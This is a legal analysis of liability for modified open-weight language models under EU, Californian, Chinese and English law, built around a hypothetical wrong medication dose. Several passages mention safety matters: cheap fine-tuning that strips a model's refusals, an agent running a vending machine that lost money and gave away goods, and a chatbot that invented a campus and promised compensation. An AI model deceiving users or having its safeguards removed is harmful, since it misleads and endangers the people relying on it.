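Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Each further token of training takes 6 × 70 billion = 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP, so a modifier reaches the one-third threshold at 5 trillion tokens. A firm that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of medical text, or very roughly 75 million words, uses 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold.

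Some makers do not publish how much text they used for training. If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For the 70-billion-weight model, the threshold drops by a factor of 63, to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 79 billion tokens.

| Change to the 70-billion-weight model | Compute used (FLOP) | Share of the ordinary line | Share of the fallback line |
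|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging its weights with another model's | 2.1 × 10^11 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 0.002% | 0.13% |
| Training on another 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10^23 | 20% | 1,260% |
| Training on another 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 | 120% | 7,560% |

The third row shows that, oddly, two firms could each train the same model on another trillion tokens and only the one that knew less about the original would become a provider. A firm can get the model's size from the weights file, so the figure it lacks is normally the number of tokens used to train the original. A maker could spare its customers this problem by publishing that number.

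The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's compute because larger models take more compute to train on the same data. Training on a trillion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP with 7 billion weights and ten times as much with 70 billion, so a fixed threshold of 10^23 FLOP would cover only the larger model. The Commission also expects that anyone who uses a third of the original compute will have changed the model enough for authorities and customers to need new information. Such a modifier has probably also used a lot of data, which matters for copyright. For the most capable models, the Commission adds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how a change on this scale would affect systemic risk.

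A modifier who passes the threshold has to document the modification and the data used for it, but not the whole model. A modifier based outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative in the EU. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier takes on all the duties in Article 55.

A new provider who publishes the modified model under a free and open licence has far fewer duties. Unless the model poses systemic risk, the provider doesn't have to meet the documentation duties or appoint a representative. It needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, neither of which is meant to warn the German firm about kidney doses.

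Cursor appears to have passed the threshold. If the Kimi base accounted for only a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much computing as the original model's, or nine times the threshold. Whether Cursor is a provider in the EU then depends on whether a model built mainly for programming still counts as general-purpose. According to Hacker and Holweg, a draft of the guidelines treated models that can only write code as too narrow. They disagreed because hospitals, banks and armies all run on code. The final version counts code as a kind of text and does not list coding models among its examples of narrow ones.

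When a customer fine-tunes a model through the maker's API, it can be hard to say which of them made the modification. The Commission regards control over the weights as an important factor, so a maker that keeps the customised weights on its own servers might remain the provider.

A firm can also become a model's provider without changing the model, if the maker has clearly excluded it from the EU market and the firm builds it into a product sold there anyway. In its notice about R1T2, TNG asks EU users to check their own compliance or stop using the model, which may not be a clear enough exclusion.

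The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion today. It describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking and says its approach may change as the technology and market develop. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that modifiers will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and presents this as support for innovation.

### California's fixed line

In 2024 California's legislature approved a bill, SB 1047, that set a fixed threshold. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned such a model became the developer of a new covered model only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. That was 30 percent of the original compute for the smallest covered models, close to the Commission's third, and a smaller share for larger ones.

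The bill differed more in how it treated modifications below the threshold. It called the resulting model a "covered model derivative" and required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Responsibility therefore stayed with the original developer until somebody else's modification passed the threshold. Many people who publish or use open models objected, for the usual reasons given against maker liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 on other grounds, arguing that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, while smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

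Under the Commission's guidelines, the original provider's continuing duties cover later development only if the provider does the work or has it done. If someone else fine-tunes the model and stays below the threshold for becoming a model provider, neither party has a provider's duties for the new version. SB 1047 would have left the original developer responsible in that case, even though it might not know the modification existed.

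### Merges and small changes

Merging models shows that the amount of computation can be a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Averaging two models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 2.1 × 10^11 operations for 70 billion weights. An ordinary graphics card can do that much arithmetic in well under a second. This is a ten-trillionth of the ordinary compute threshold, yet it produces a new model whose behaviour nobody can infer directly from the two originals.

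A different way of counting would reverse this result. To decide whether a merged model has systemic risk, the Commission includes the compute used to train the models that were merged. Two models trained separately with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP each would total 1.26 × 10^25, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, although neither model reaches it alone. But the person who merged them would have used almost no compute themselves, so they would probably not be a provider. The merged model could then count as having systemic risk but have no provider to carry out the safety duties.

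One could argue instead that the compute used to train the second parent counts towards the modification. On that reading, almost every merge of two similar models would cross the one-third threshold, including those that hobbyists make at home. The European Commission does not settle this question or explain how to count two parents fine-tuned from the same base, which is the usual case in merging.

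Several firms can also modify a model in turn without any of them reaching the threshold. Suppose four firms in turn each train the 70-billion-weight model on another 1.5 trillion tokens. Each adds a tenth of the original compute, so together they add 40 percent. None of them is a provider, because the guidelines contain no rule for adding up the work of different firms. If each firm compares its own training with the total compute of the model it received, including earlier additions, the threshold rises slightly each time.

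A draft of the guidelines would have covered some of these series. It also made a modifier the provider if the combined compute of the original model and the modification exceeded 10^25 FLOP for the first time. If the original had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modification using another 12 percent would have been enough. Hacker and Holweg welcomed this clause because without it firms could avoid the strictest duties by splitting the work between them. The final text's section on modifiers does not include it.

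Short training runs are a more common problem than either of these. A small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour widely and unexpectedly, and altering the weights to stop a model refusing dangerous requests may take very little computing. Other changes involve no training, so the compute threshold does not cover them either. For example, a firm can give a model new standing instructions or connect it to a collection of documents from which it draws its answers. Hacker and Holweg think most such changes should leave the firm's status as it is, but they make an exception for instructions to produce hate speech or deceive people.

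The threshold can also be too broad. A university that trained a model on 6 trillion tokens of Finnish and Estonian would cross it even if the model became no more dangerous.

The Commission has an answer to this in principle, because the one-third figure is only an indicator. The underlying test is a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a regulator could apply it to a short but dangerous fine-tune. But the Commission tells modifiers in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and a firm that relied on this would have reason to complain if the Commission then fined it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the final decision would rest with the EU's Court of Justice.

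### The modifier as manufacturer

The product liability directive has no compute threshold. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on the safety rules for that kind of product. If those rules set no test, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also changes the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens could meet this test if it turned a general model into a medical adviser. A modifier who then puts the product on the market counts as a manufacturer, and the normal ten-year expiry period for claims starts again.

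Hacker and Holweg want the directive and the AI Act to match, so that every new provider would also be a new manufacturer. This would be simpler for firms. But the Commission's guidelines cover only the AI Act and expressly exclude liability, so a court could treat a modifier as a manufacturer even if its changes were far below the one-third threshold. They accept that this might happen.

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. If a garage replaces a car's brakes and the airbag later fails, the garage can show that its work did not affect the airbag. A language model has no such separate parts. Fine-tuning and merging can alter every weight, and a modifier would struggle to show which weights led to a particular wrong dose. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small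 addition to them. A modifier who used it could argue that the original weights were an unaffected part, but the answer that harmed the patient would still have come from the original weights and the addition together.

Hacker and Holweg would instead assign liability based on how the model behaves. If the unmodified model does not give the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate, only the modifier pays. If it does, the original maker pays. If the modification made an existing fault worse, each of them may be liable for the whole loss. This seems a sensible way to read the defence, and it is easier to apply to open-weight models because anyone can keep a copy of the original and put the same questions to both versions. A maker that sells access through an API may have retired the original model by the time of the trial.

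The directive therefore gives modifiers a stronger reason to be careful than the guidelines do. A firm that fine-tunes a model and sells the result can be far below the Commission's threshold and still owe compensation for harm caused by the parts it changed, or by any part it cannot prove it left unchanged.

### Tests based on risk

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 and the problems with merging are both reasons to look at what a modified model can do. Under the strictest approach Hacker and Holweg discuss, a regulator would presume that every fine-tune is substantial until tests show that the risks have not changed. This would suit the purpose of the AI Act, but many small firms could not carry out the tests.

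They prefer to keep the one-third threshold and add "consequence scanning". The modifier would list the ways the changed model could fail and assess how severe, how likely and how easy to notice each failure would be. If the scan revealed a major risk, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used. Fine-tuning on well-kept industrial data would normally raise no concern, but fine-tuning on hate speech or removing a model's refusals would. The American firm in the medication case would probably become a provider on this test, because wrong doses would be near the top of any list of a medical model's possible failures.

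The modifier carries out the scan itself, which creates a conflict of interest. Hacker and Holweg say that firms will, and should, arrange their affairs to avoid becoming providers, and a firm that takes this advice has a reason not to look too hard for major risks. The compute threshold is crude, but an outsider who knows how many tokens each firm used can check it quickly. Some of their other proposals would make scans easier to check. The original maker would test the base model in general use, the modifier would test the new version in its intended setting, and a database would list general-purpose models and their modifications. Small firms would get simpler procedures but keep full liability.

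A regulator could also test the original and modified models on the same dangerous tasks, and treat the modifier as a provider if the new version performed markedly worse on safety or was markedly more capable of causing harm. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability and says it may use benchmarks in future to decide which models are general-purpose. With such tests, the regulator could catch a dangerous merge and disregard the Finnish training run. But the regulator would find only what the tests measured, and questions about biological weapons would not have revealed an error about kidney doses.

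For high-risk systems, Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish criteria for a substantial modification, with lists of changes that do and do not count. The criteria would cover changes to the model, the system around it, its safeguards and human oversight. EU guidance on medical devices already contains such examples and a flowchart, and draft guidance on the cybersecurity of digital products includes a test of whether an update opens new ways to attack them. An engineer could use such a list without a lawyer, but somebody would have to keep revising it.

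Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, because firms might otherwise put off improvements for fear of another assessment. He also suggests that the Commission consider checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, and notes that this would have a cost. CERRE's series of papers had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which update their software constantly and would gain from lenient treatment of updates. The periodic check would go against these companies' interests, which makes it the more persuasive of the two suggestions.

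Even regular checks on each system can miss a risk that arises from the way systems interact. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses software from one vendor to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. Systems from other vendors use that score to advise on anaesthetic and to set how readily a ward alarm sounds. The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. Nobody has substantially modified anything, but the alarm system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it with, and it may work less well.

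In *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the European Commission promised guidance during 2026 on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. Shortly after 7 May, it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but it had not yet published the other two sets when Schnurr wrote in June. The EU is also revising the general product rules from which the Act takes its idea of a substantial modification, so the new guidance may soon need revising too.

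## The view that the firm using the model should answer and open release should be exempt

The first two views would hold either the firm that pretrained the model or the people who later changed it responsible for the French patient's injury. Under a third view, responsibility falls first on the firms that put the model to use, which in the medication case are the German company that built the app and the French clinic that followed its advice. Some who hold this view also make the stronger claim that people who publish weights free of charge, as the Chinese, American and Japanese parties did, should not be liable for what others do with them.

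### Knowledge of the setting

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made the argument in 2024 while opposing California's SB 1047, saying that lawmakers should regulate applications rather than technology. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, they would close down or build motors too weak to be useful.

A base model has more uses than a motor, and each use needs different checks. The German firm knows that its app recommends doses, so it can require a kidney test result before the app shows one. The clinic knows more, because it has the patient's blood tests and can compare the recommended dose with the drug's leaflet in a minute or two. Calabresi proposed that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, and by that test the clinic is a strong candidate.

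*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine. Better models and oversight tools greatly improved the system's performance in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Because good results in one office did not carry over to the other, a firm that adopts such a system has reason to test it on its own premises first.

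The firm using the model also decides how carefully people check the output. Reed and colleagues warn that staff assigned to review an AI's suggestions may end up just approving them. Only their employer can train them and organise their work to prevent this. But Reed and colleagues also cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that whoever answers for a risk should know about it and be able to control it. The clinic could refuse the app's advice, but it could not see or change what was wrong with the model.

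### The deployer's duties in the AI Act

The AI Act puts part of this view into law for high-risk systems. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. For the clinic, this could mean entering each patient's kidney results.

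A deployer that has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions must stop using it and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider at once, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The clinic would therefore report the wrong dose to the German firm. Article 26 does not require the clinic to tell the Chinese, American or Japanese parties, so the people who know most about the weights might never hear of the injury.

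These duties belong to the postponed rules on high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives a separate date for each kind of system:

| Kind of high-risk system | Examples | Start of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use | Recruitment, education, border management | 2 December 2027 |
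| Safety component of a product under EU safety law | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If the German app counts as a medical device that an outside body has to check, Article 26 will bind the clinic only from August 2028. The rules will cover systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private clinic that installed the app in 2027 and never received a major new version might therefore never have these duties.

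Article 26 also does not make the user answer for everything. The user's most important duty is to follow the provider's instructions. A clinic that did so, and had trained staff oversee the model, would have met most of its duties under the Act even if the instructions never mentioned kidneys.

### China's rules for services offered to the public

China places most duties on the firm that offers AI to the public, whoever trained the model. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover any organisation or person that uses generative AI to serve the public in mainland China, including through an API. These providers are responsible for the output as producers of online content. They must use lawfully sourced base models, run a complaints system and deal with illegal content by stopping it, removing it and retraining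 the model. A firm that only rents access to somebody else's model would find it hard to retrain.

The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They therefore do not cover a hospital that uses a model only among its staff. They also seem not to cover a developer that publishes weights but runs no service, although the text does not mention open weights.

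Chinese courts have applied these rules in disputes over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first in February 2024. The defendant ran a website whose chatbot and image generator used another company's model through an API. The company holding the Chinese rights to Ultraman asked the site for "Ultraman Dyna", received a recognisable picture and sued for 300,000 yuan.

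According to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024), the court held that the website had infringed the rights to copy and adapt the Ultraman character. It rejected the website's defence that an outside supplier provided the image service. It ordered the website to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and to block similar pictures with measures such as keyword filters. The court refused to order the website to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the website had not trained the model. The model's supplier was not a party to the case, so the court did not rule on its liability.

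The second dispute, *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology* (CMS), involved fine-tuned models. The defendant's platform let users upload pictures, choose a base model and train a LoRA, a small addition to the model's weights. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes how a user did this with Ultraman pictures. The user could then share the LoRA, and others could combine it with a base model to produce near-copies of the character. The platform argued that it only supplied a neutral tool and that Chinese law protects hosts of other people's content.

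The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024 that the platform had not copied Ultraman itself but had contributed to its users' infringement by failing to take reasonable care, Hogan Lovells reports. The platform earned money from memberships and rewarded users for publishing models. It displayed the Ultraman models on its homepage, where anyone could recognise the character. Its terms said that it did not review uploads, and it began blocking them only after the lawsuit. The court also reasoned that the platform should have foreseen the copying, because a general image model produces fairly unpredictable pictures but one with the Ultraman LoRA produced the character reliably.

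The platform had to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) and delete the infringing pictures and LoRA models, but not everything its users had uploaded. The rights holder, which had asked for 300,000 yuan, appealed. On 30 December 2024 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment and rejected a further claim of unfair competition.

This reasoning could apply to a site that hosts the Japanese merge. A host faces more legal risk if it promotes a model, profits from it and could easily recognise the problem than if it merely stores the file. But a wrong kidney dose is much harder to spot on a homepage than a famous superhero.

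A Shanghai court reached a different result on 3 November 2025 over Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025) records that a user had trained a LoRA on copyrighted pictures, and a Chinese headline on the same page gives the user's damages as 50,000 yuan. The court cleared the platform. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the platform had set up a complaints system and put copyright terms in its user agreement, and no one had shown it was at fault. The ruling supports making the user answer first, although the platform kept its protection only because it had taken precautions.

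Another ruling is closer to the medication case because it concerned false information. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received details of a campus that did not exist. The chatbot's replies repeated the claim, included a promise of 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and invited the user to sue, which the user did. Liang explains in an article for the law firm Gowling WLG that the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the company and that generative AI is a service, not a product, so strict liability did not apply. Sixth Tone reported that the user lost, having had to prove both that the company was at fault and that the error caused harm.

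If the injury had happened in China, the patient would probably have to show that the German firm or the clinic had been careless. The app's lack of a kidney check might be enough to show this. The Chinese decisions therefore place responsibility on those close to the model's use, but only if they were at fault. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (2026) notes that in one line of copyright cases, courts look closely at the service provider's involvement and control.

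### English law and the careless user

English law tends more towards holding the user responsible. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on how existing law applies to harm from AI. The statement does not bind judges, who have decided very few such cases.

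Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a careless user is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrow application. The maker of a general model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable when others use it in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that advised on the statement.

The taskforce's main example is a radiologist, who owes a patient the same duty of care with or without AI. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of the statement, lists several ways a professional might breach that duty, including using an untested system without checking it first and failing to review its output. A professional could also be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have used it, so a clinic could not avoid every claim by refusing to buy the app.

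English law is stricter with hospitals, which cannot delegate their duty to keep patients safe. A public hospital trust could have to pay for a fault in a diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. This makes the claim simple for the patient, but the trust pays first for an error it may have been unable to detect.

The developer of a tool like the German app may owe a duty to patients if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to occur, go unnoticed by the doctor and cause harm. A&O Shearman calls such firms the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to pass the loss back to the model's maker. A firm that builds on free weights is in the worst position because it has no contract to renegotiate, and the MIT licence, one of the most common for open models, supplies the weights "as is" and disclaims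 all liability.

The taskforce does not fully exempt model makers. In a statement quoted by Pinsent Masons, it says it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. It also thinks it "not impossible" that someone who builds a dangerous model without suitable safeguards could be liable for its misuse, though such cases would be rare. In this respect, it compares the maker of a general model to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of a powerful model could do much more damage than misuse of a knife.

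Strict liability in English law currently covers AI in a physical product, such as a car, but generally not software sold on its own. A patient injured in England through the app would therefore normally have to prove carelessness. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, has announced a review of this rule.

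### The AI Act's exemption for open models

Unlike these English and Chinese rules, EU law gives free release a special status. The AI Act exempts publishers of open models that meet certain conditions from the documentation duties and from the need for an EU representative, whether they built the model or only modified it.

The European Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights already makes a model fairly transparent. However, little can be learned about the training data from the weights, so the copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory.

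To qualify for the exemption, the maker has to publish the weights and describe the model's architecture and use. The description of its use must cover at least the model's capabilities and limitations and the technical means of building it into a product. Public information about the limitations helps the German firm, but a general remark that the model may make medical errors would probably meet the requirement, and the firm would not be entitled to the fuller documentation.

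The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. It can require people to credit the original maker and to share their own versions on the same terms. It cannot ban commercial use or require a separate licence for products with many users. The Commission also accepts proportionate and objective restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, so the Chinese firm could probably forbid unsupervised dosing advice and still keep the exemption.

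The maker also must not charge for the model, and the Commission interprets payment broadly. A model fails this condition if commercial users have to pay, or if people can reach it only through the maker's own website, where they pay or see advertisements. Collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the maker uses the data only to keep the model secure. The maker can still sell optional support, or premium versions alongside the free one. Transactions between very small firms are exempt from this condition.

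Three licences from 2025 and 2026 show how the test works:

| Licence | Terms that matter | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, used for DeepSeek's R1 and TNG's R1T2 | Users must keep the copyright notice | Meets the licence condition |
| Modified MIT, used for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the model's name | Unclear |
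| Meta's licence and use policy for Llama 4 | Firms with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission; companies based in the EU receive no rights to the models | Fails |

The Kimi licence is the hardest to judge. The Commission allows terms that ensure credit, and displaying a name is a form of credit. But it objects to restrictions that depend on the number of users, and Moonshot's requirement applies only above a certain size. The Commission's example of a forbidden term would make large firms obtain another licence. Moonshot does not require this, so its licence probably qualifies.

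Meta's terms for Llama 4 do not qualify for the exemption, for two reasons. They set the kind of user threshold that the Commission gives as an example of a disqualifying restriction, and they withhold the model from European companies. A European company that built Llama 4 into a product anyway might become the model's provider under the rule on models whose makers have excluded them from the EU.

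The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek trained V3, the base for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Counting only the weights in use, training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, nearly four times the threshold. No licence could secure the exemption for a model trained on that scale. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk.

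The Act contains two smaller exemptions. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or have to meet its transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of parts for a high-risk system to agree in writing to help its provider, but it exempts people who publish free tools and components other than general-purpose models.

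The EU therefore accepts the stronger claim only in part. It frees publishers of less powerful models from some paperwork, assuming that openness serves the same purpose. The exemption does not address who pays an injured person.

### Free software in the product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new product liability directive, covers compensation and excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion's stated aim is to avoid hampering research and innovation. Contributing to such software, or putting it on an open repository, does not by itself count as placing a product on the market.

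The injured person may still receive compensation. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software as though it had written it. In the medication case, suppose that the error came entirely from the Japanese merge. The directive would not cover the person in Japan, who worked alone and unpaid. The German firm would be strictly liable for its defective app, and the fact that the faulty part was free would be no defence.

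This arrangement gives the German firm a reason to test free models before using them, and it exempts volunteers from liability. It fails when there is no manufacturer between the publisher and the person who is hurt. If the patient had downloaded the merged model and consulted it at home, the patient would have no app seller to sue.

### Whether weights are software

The directive treats software as a product but excludes information. According to its recitals, the explanations at the front of an EU law, product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books, or to "the mere source code of software". A file of weights is a long list of numbers, and a computer needs a separate program to load it and perform the calculations. On this reading, the file the Chinese firm published is closer to a book of tables than to a machine, and the firm would escape strict liability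 even if it had charged for it.

The comparison between weights and a book is weaker than it looks. A person who follows bad advice in a book has read it and decided to act, whereas weights determine what a program does when it runs, without anyone reading them. The recitals stress that software can cause damage "through its execution", and their examples include AI systems but not AI models, which the AI Act treats as less than a complete system.

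Under another recital, digital manufacturing files, such as a design for a 3D printer, count as products because they contain the functional information that controls a machine. Weights control a computer in much the same way. But the recital covers only files for making physical objects, and a lawyer for the Chinese firm could argue that an exception for one kind of file implies that other files are not products.

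The directive's exclusion for free software suggests that publishing code can amount to supplying software. If published code were always mere information, the European Union would hardly have needed to exclude non-commercial open-source software, since most of it would already have been outside the directive. If publishing code can count as supplying software, so can publishing weights. Most open-weight releases also include some of the code and settings needed to run the model.

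A court may be able to avoid the question. The directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that forms part of a product or connects to it. The manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. Weights inside the German app would fit this definition even if they are not software in their own right. No court has ruled on the point, since the directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. On balance, though, publishers of weights would be unwise to rely on courts treating them like publishers of books.

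### When a free release is commercial

The second unsettled question probably matters more, because the exclusion protects only releases outside a commercial activity. The Japanese merge is the clearest example of such a release, and a university's research model should usually qualify too. The directive presumes that non-profit organisations are normally not acting commercially when they supply free software. A company that charges a price is plainly acting commercially, and so is one that takes personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

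Companies that give away weights mostly do so for indirect reasons. DeepSeek publishes its models and sells API access to them. Alibaba sells cloud computing that customers can use to run Qwen. TNG is a consulting firm, and its merges show potential clients what its engineers can do.

Under the recitals, free supply can still have "an economic or business character", as when products are handed out in a sponsoring campaign. The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, uses the same idea of commercial activity. Under its recitals, such activity includes providing a software platform through which a firm earns money from other services. A court that followed this approach might well treat DeepSeek's and Alibaba's releases as commercial. TNG's would be harder to classify, since its consulting clients need not use the merged models.

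However, almost every company hopes to gain something from what it publishes, if only a better reputation among programmers. If that hope were enough to make a release commercial, the exclusion would protect hobbyists, universities and charities but hardly any companies. Legislators may have wanted this, since the recitals specifically favour non-profit organisations and do not mention free releases by companies.

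Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a maker can sell optional services alongside a free model and remain exempt from the Act's documentation duties, but the guidelines do not apply to liability. DeepSeek could therefore avoid those duties because it does not charge for its weights, and still be strictly liable for them because giving them away supports its business.

This uncertainty is a problem for everyone in the chain. The American fine-tuner in the medication case published its model for free, but it may still count as a manufacturer if it also sells medical AI services. The patient would have to investigate the fine-tuner's business before knowing whether a claim was worth bringing.

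### Releases that nobody can recall

The main objection to exempting open release is that nobody can recall published weights. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues develop it in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and add that the developer cannot see how people use the model or make them install a corrected version. They conclude that the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models, and recommend alternatives such as releasing a model in stages.

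The Commission can require a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, but the order would not reach copies that people have already saved.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They agree that developers cannot withdraw open models and have more difficulty monitoring their use. But they argue that critics should measure how much risk open models add to what people could already do with closed models or a search engine. They reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found that most of it had not made this comparison. They also point to benefits of openness, including wider access for researchers and less concentration of power in a few companies.

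That is a good reply to someone who wants to ban open release because of possible misuse, but it is less relevant to compensation for an ordinary mistake. The French patient was harmed by such a mistake, not by a criminal who might have found another tool. The German firm chose this particular model, and a sounder one might have given the right dose. Similar risks in other models would not justify exempting the publisher of a defective one from liability.

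Exempting publishers could also discourage them from maintaining their models. Under the product liability directive, a product remains within its manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. English law may contain a similar incentive. The UK taskforce thinks a firm is more likely to have taken on a duty of care if it has sent out updates to fix dangers. It relies partly on *Tulip Trading*, a 2023 decision in which the Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers of open-source cryptocurrency software owed duties to its users, because they controlled the code and corrected its bugs.

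A publisher could conclude that it is safer to release a model and never update it. A&O Shearman thinks other risks will probably outweigh this temptation, because a firm that withholds a fix may breach an existing duty and makes an injury more likely. This argument holds for a company that expects to be liable anyway, but it is weak for a publisher whose exemption leaves it with no duty to breach.

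The other main objection concerns the users who take on the risk. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in a model product liability bill, repeats the complaint about contracts that shift liability to smaller firms. That complaint also applies to free release, because small firms with limited ability to test a model accept the licence, and any disclaimer in it, by downloading the file.

Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to make this worse, because agents widen the gaps between what model makers, system builders and deployers know. The newspaper in the vending machine experiment could see the losses growing, but it could not have learned from its own records why the system ordered fish. According to Reed and colleagues, firms earlier in a chain often withhold what they know about risks, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality.

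Supporters of open models can answer that a model with open weights is easier to test than one available only through an API. The German firm can run the merged model on thousands of invented patients, examine its inner workings and keep the same version for years, whereas the maker of a model behind an API might replace it overnight. This is an advantage for a software company with engineers, but a clinic with ten staff has neither the time nor the skill for such tests and would depend on the German firm whether or not the weights were open.

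The case for holding users responsible is therefore stronger for the German firm than for the clinic, whose role is to check advice against what it knows about its own patients. Exempting publishers is easiest to justify for people like the Japanese volunteer, because strict liability could ruin them and a company selling the merged model can take over the risk.

For companies that publish powerful models, it makes more sense to concentrate duties before release, when they can still test and change the weights. Regulation 2026/1744 already takes a similar approach in its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Open releases are not exempt. If such images are a foreseeable result, a provider must build in reasonable safeguards, for instance by cleaning the training data or training the model to refuse. These safeguards should withstand foreseeable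 attempts to bypass them that do not involve significant technical changes. If people later defeat them, the provider need only take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system.

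## The view that the injured person may claim from anyone in the chain

The French patient in the medication case has never seen the model's weights and cannot pay engineers to find out who introduced the error. A rule that makes one party pay helps the patient only if they can show that this party caused the error. Some lawyers and legislators would therefore let the patient claim the whole loss from any firm that shares liability for it, and leave that firm to recover what it can from the others. The EU's new product liability directive takes this approach.

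### The case for paying the patient first

Courts faced the same difficulty long before AI. In *Summers v. Tice*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1948, two hunters carelessly fired shotguns towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. Under the ordinary rules he might have received nothing, although one of the two had certainly injured him. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss.

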